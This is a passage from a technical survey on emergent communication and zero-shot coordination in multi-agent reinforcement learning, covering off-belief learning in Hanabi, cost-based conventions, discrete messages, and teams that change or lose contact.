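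Hu and colleagues tested this in a small game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must name it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. She can also end the game and earn 1 point. Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code, so pairs that had not trained together scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning showed the animal and always scored 5.

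The light bulb corresponds to a symbol in the corridor. A random speaker's symbols carry no information, so a listener trained by off-belief learning ignores them, and the speaker then has no reason to prefer one symbol over another. The next round of off-belief learning starts from that uninformative speaker and has the same result. In principle, then, repeating the procedure never produces a code in the corridor.

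In Hanabi, repeating it does help, because hints have literal meanings. An agent at level 2 assumes that its partner gave useful hints, as a level 1 agent would, and can infer more from the partner's choice of hint. The table gives average scores in two-player games. The last column gives scores for play with a bot that imitates human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
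|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents differed in network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Scores also depend on the partner. With a bot that relied on colour hints, level 4 agents scored 21.78 and other-play agents scored 4.05. With an other-play agent that relied on number hints, level 4 agents scored 14.46.

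Off-belief learning requires a simulator that can replay possible past situations, and its guarantee covers only games in which agents take turns. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous actions in a fixed order, but the order can change the resulting policy.

### Hanabi scores in 2026

Agents that play well with agents from other training runs of the same method (strong cross-play) may still play poorly with other partners. According to *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), ordinary policy-gradient agents from different runs become much more compatible if training strongly rewards randomness and the agents afterwards always take their most probable action. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested such agents with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows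 written conventions that human players use.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient (IPPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
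| The same, with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Extra randomness made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better with human-like partners. Every run had evidently settled on the same conventions, which were not the ones people use.

Language models had two hours to write and test each Hanabi program in the table. No run had access to the other runs' programs or results, and the finished programs played without help from the models. The last row shows a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the actions of GPT-6 Astra's program, which followed the written conventions. The network scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot did with itself (21.05).

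Chirra and colleagues also used Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. In two of its layouts, partners have to establish a convention during the episode. Self-play agents earned 145 and 194 points with their own partners, but −81 and −30 with agents from other runs. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs earned 172 and 218 when paired with each other. The researchers found that some of these programs watched for departures from a convention and then tried to establish a new one.

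Language models that have never been paired before still have some common background, because they were trained on similar text. Prior knowledge of the test probably explains only part of the result. Overcooked V2 has six layouts, and GPT-6 Astra was unable to name even one of them, but the programs it wrote still beat the earlier methods.

### When costs give strangers a code

If all meanings are equally frequent and all symbols are interchangeable and carry no penalty, agents that have not trained together have no way to agree on what a single symbol means. They can agree if some meanings are more frequent than others and some symbols carry a larger penalty than others, because the best code then uses the symbol with the smallest penalty for the most frequent meaning.

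Suppose the four symbols in the unequal corridor reduce the return by 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Assigning them in that order to the rooms, from most to least likely, gives a return of 0.95, which is higher than any other code gives. If the rooms are equally likely, all 24 codes give 0.925, so the reductions alone do not help strangers choose the same code. If the rooms are unequally likely but two symbols reduce the return by the same amount, two codes tie for best, and strangers may confuse the two rooms those symbols stand for.

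Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, tested this with five goals and 17 signals. One signal carried the smallest penalty, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, each group with its own penalty. Their method compares trained pairs of agents to find which signals are interchangeable, then uses other-play. The table gives the scores with new partners.

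| | Equally frequent goals | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most frequent goal | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Free signals | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Signals with different costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The researchers measured success as the probability that the listener gave to the right goal. On this measure, a listener that ignores the signal and gives each goal a probability equal to its frequency would average 0.28. The score of 0.27 looks worse than ignoring the signal mainly because of this choice of measure.

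Agents may not find the best code even when there is only one. With ten signals of different costs, ordinary self-play pairs scored only 0.42 with strangers, and they reached 0.96 only after the researchers kept the best tenth of them. In the corridor above, swapping the symbols for the two least likely rooms lowers the return only from 0.95 to 0.945, so learners have little reason to correct the mistake. The earlier paper *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap. All pairs scored 0.97 with their own partners, but success with strangers was 0.15 without an energy cost and 0.58 with one.

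A built-in channel may already provide such a difference, because sending a signal usually reduces the return more than staying silent. Suppose every signal in the unequal corridor reduces the return by 0.2. Strangers can treat silence as "room 1" and any signal as "room 2", which gives a return of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reverse code gives 0.62, so the better choice is clear. A team that trained together could reach 0.88, but 0.64 is still much better than the 0.4 available without communication.

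### Speakers and listeners that trained apart

In *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether discrete messages help agents with different experiences. Each agent had a speaker network that turned an image into a message and a listener network that rebuilt the image. Each agent trained alone, mostly on one class of images, such as a single handwritten digit, plus some images from other classes. The researchers varied this shared portion from 5% to 90%, then connected each speaker to the other agents' listeners and measured the error in the rebuilt images.

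One study compared messages of real numbers from a plain autoencoder with messages of one or 32 entries from a learned codebook. With 32 entries, the average error on three image collections was 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than with real numbers, and on a set of retinal scans it was 7.1% lower. With one entry, the results were about the same as with real numbers.

Discrete messages did worse than a better continuous system, the variational autoencoder, whose training adds noise to the messages and keeps their values close to a standard distribution. The autoencoder had the lowest error when the agents shared few images. In one mixed system, discrete messages did better once the agents shared more than 90% of their images, but this advantage disappeared when agents used only one kind of message. A plausible explanation is that the variational autoencoder and the codebook both keep messages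 within a limited range, so a new partner's messages look more familiar. If so, the benefit comes from limiting the range and does not require symbols.

The experiment is also very different from a channel with four symbols. Each entry in a codebook of 512 carries up to 9 bits, so 32 entries carry up to 288. The listener also receives the speaker's codebook vectors. If it received only the entries' numbers, it would have to look them up in its own codebook, where the same numbers might stand for something else. The agents rebuilt images and did not learn from reward, so the results are weak evidence about teams that have to act.

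### When the warehouse changes

Even familiar partners may need to communicate something new when their surroundings change. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the robot warehouse in which two robots can send messages. Each robot predicts its next observation, compares the prediction with what it sees, and sends a compressed version of the difference. It can also send bits that it learns to choose through reward, as in RIAL.

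After 10 million training steps, the researchers either added delivery points or moved the shelves towards the walls, where other shelves blocked some of them. The robots then trained for a short further period. The table gives average deliveries per episode over five runs.

| Messages | Original warehouse | More delivery points | Shelves by the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
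| Bits learned from reward | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Surprise | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| Both | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.45 |
| None, with centralized training (MAPPO) | 2.54 | 2.45 | 1.31 |

Robots that sent both kinds of message did better than the other independently trained robots in all three warehouses, even though the total message length was the same for every communicating team. They already had this advantage before anything changed, and moving the shelves cut their deliveries by 42%, compared with 38% for robots without messages. Lee and colleagues conclude that the combination helps robots adapt, but the figures show only that it improved overall performance, not that it reduced the loss when conditions changed.

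### Occasional contact

Agents may also lose the regular contact they had in training. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated satellites that act at different intervals and exchange information only when they are close together and active at the same moment. The intervals vary between training episodes, and the tests use a different range. A graph transformer, a network that handles changing sets of connections, learns how much weight to give each contact.

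With ten satellites, this system used 5% of its opportunities to communicate, and every satellite reached its goal in 86% of episodes. A competing method, Actor-Attention-Critic, used 8%, and every satellite reached its goal in every episode, with fewer collisions. Sparse communication was therefore workable, but in this case the system that communicated less had worse results.

In a second task, towers guided rovers that could not see their surroundings. Each tower could send one of five signals, and the tower-rover pairs changed every episode. Dolan and colleagues' system succeeded in 50% of episodes, compared with 56% for Actor-Attention-Critic, but it sent fewer messages and took less time. All the towers and rovers had trained together, so the task did not test communication between agents that had learned separate codes.

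### Adding or losing an agent

A centralized policy normally has a fixed place for each agent's observations and actions. For the joint controller in the 2016 traffic experiments, an eleventh car would enlarge the 500-by-500 matrix to 550 by 550, adding 52,500 untrained weights. CommNet can accept another car without adding weights because all the cars share the same ones, though its policy may still work poorly in heavier traffic.

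Losing an agent leaves an empty place in the controller's input, which the controller can learn to handle if its training includes empty places. Designers can reserve spare places for newcomers in the same way. An agent that only loses its connection to the controller has no policy of its own to fall back on. A decentralized agent can keep acting, although it may misinterpret the missing messages. In the unequal corridor, a listener that reads silence as "room 1" cannot tell whether its speaker has failed. It still succeeds 40% of the time, because silence stands for the most likely room. If silence meant "room 4", it would succeed only 10% of the time.

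The experiments below offer only indirect evidence, because none compares a centralized policy with a team that uses a few symbols after the same change in team size. Dolan and colleagues report results for teams of 3, 5, 7 and 10, but they do not change a team's size unexpectedly. Their system removes satellites from the communication graph once they reach their goals, but these departures are planned. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which systems handled numbers of agents not seen in training, but say these systems need observations in a strict format based on identifiable objects.

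A newcomer's signalling code matters as much as its place in the network. A copy of an existing agent already has the team's code, while an agent from elsewhere may share only 1/K of it. Mixed teams of language models in ALEM also coordinated worse than uniform teams, though misunderstanding may not have been the cause.

### Does a small alphabet make a code more adaptable?

One argument for small alphabets is that a symbol discards detail, so the listener cannot come to depend on features that later change. If new paint on the doors slightly alters the speaker's scores for the four symbols, the speaker will usually send the same symbol as before. But if the highest score moves to another symbol, the listener walks to the wrong room, whereas a slight change in a continuous vector might have made no difference.

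The experiments give this argument limited support. Between isolated agents, codebook messages did better than those from a plain autoencoder but worse than those from a variational one. In the foraging games, increasing the alphabet from 4 symbols to 32 made almost no difference to success with training partners, and agents with 4 symbols often failed in a new layout. In Kaszyński's study, splitting a message into two symbols helped with new combinations even though the number of possible messages stayed the same.

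A disadvantage of small alphabets is that a team cannot name something its designers did not foresee. Suppose the corridor gains a fifth room and all five are equally likely. With four symbols and an immediate choice, the team can succeed at most 80% of the time. A vector channel has room for a fifth message, but the old listener has never learned to walk to the fifth room, so it too will normally succeed at most 80% of the time until it trains again.

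More capacity becomes useful once the agents can learn a new code. A team with vectors could then reach 100%, but a team with symbols could come close by sometimes sending a second symbol. It could use three symbols for three of the rooms and the fourth to mean "wait for another symbol", with the next symbol distinguishing the other two rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

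A lack of symbols therefore limits agents, but they often fail with new partners long before they reach that limit. All the agents in the 2026 Hanabi comparison could give the same small set of hints, yet their average scores with the Will-Hanabi bot ranged from 3.96 to 21.97. The highest scores came from agents that had learned the bot's conventions.
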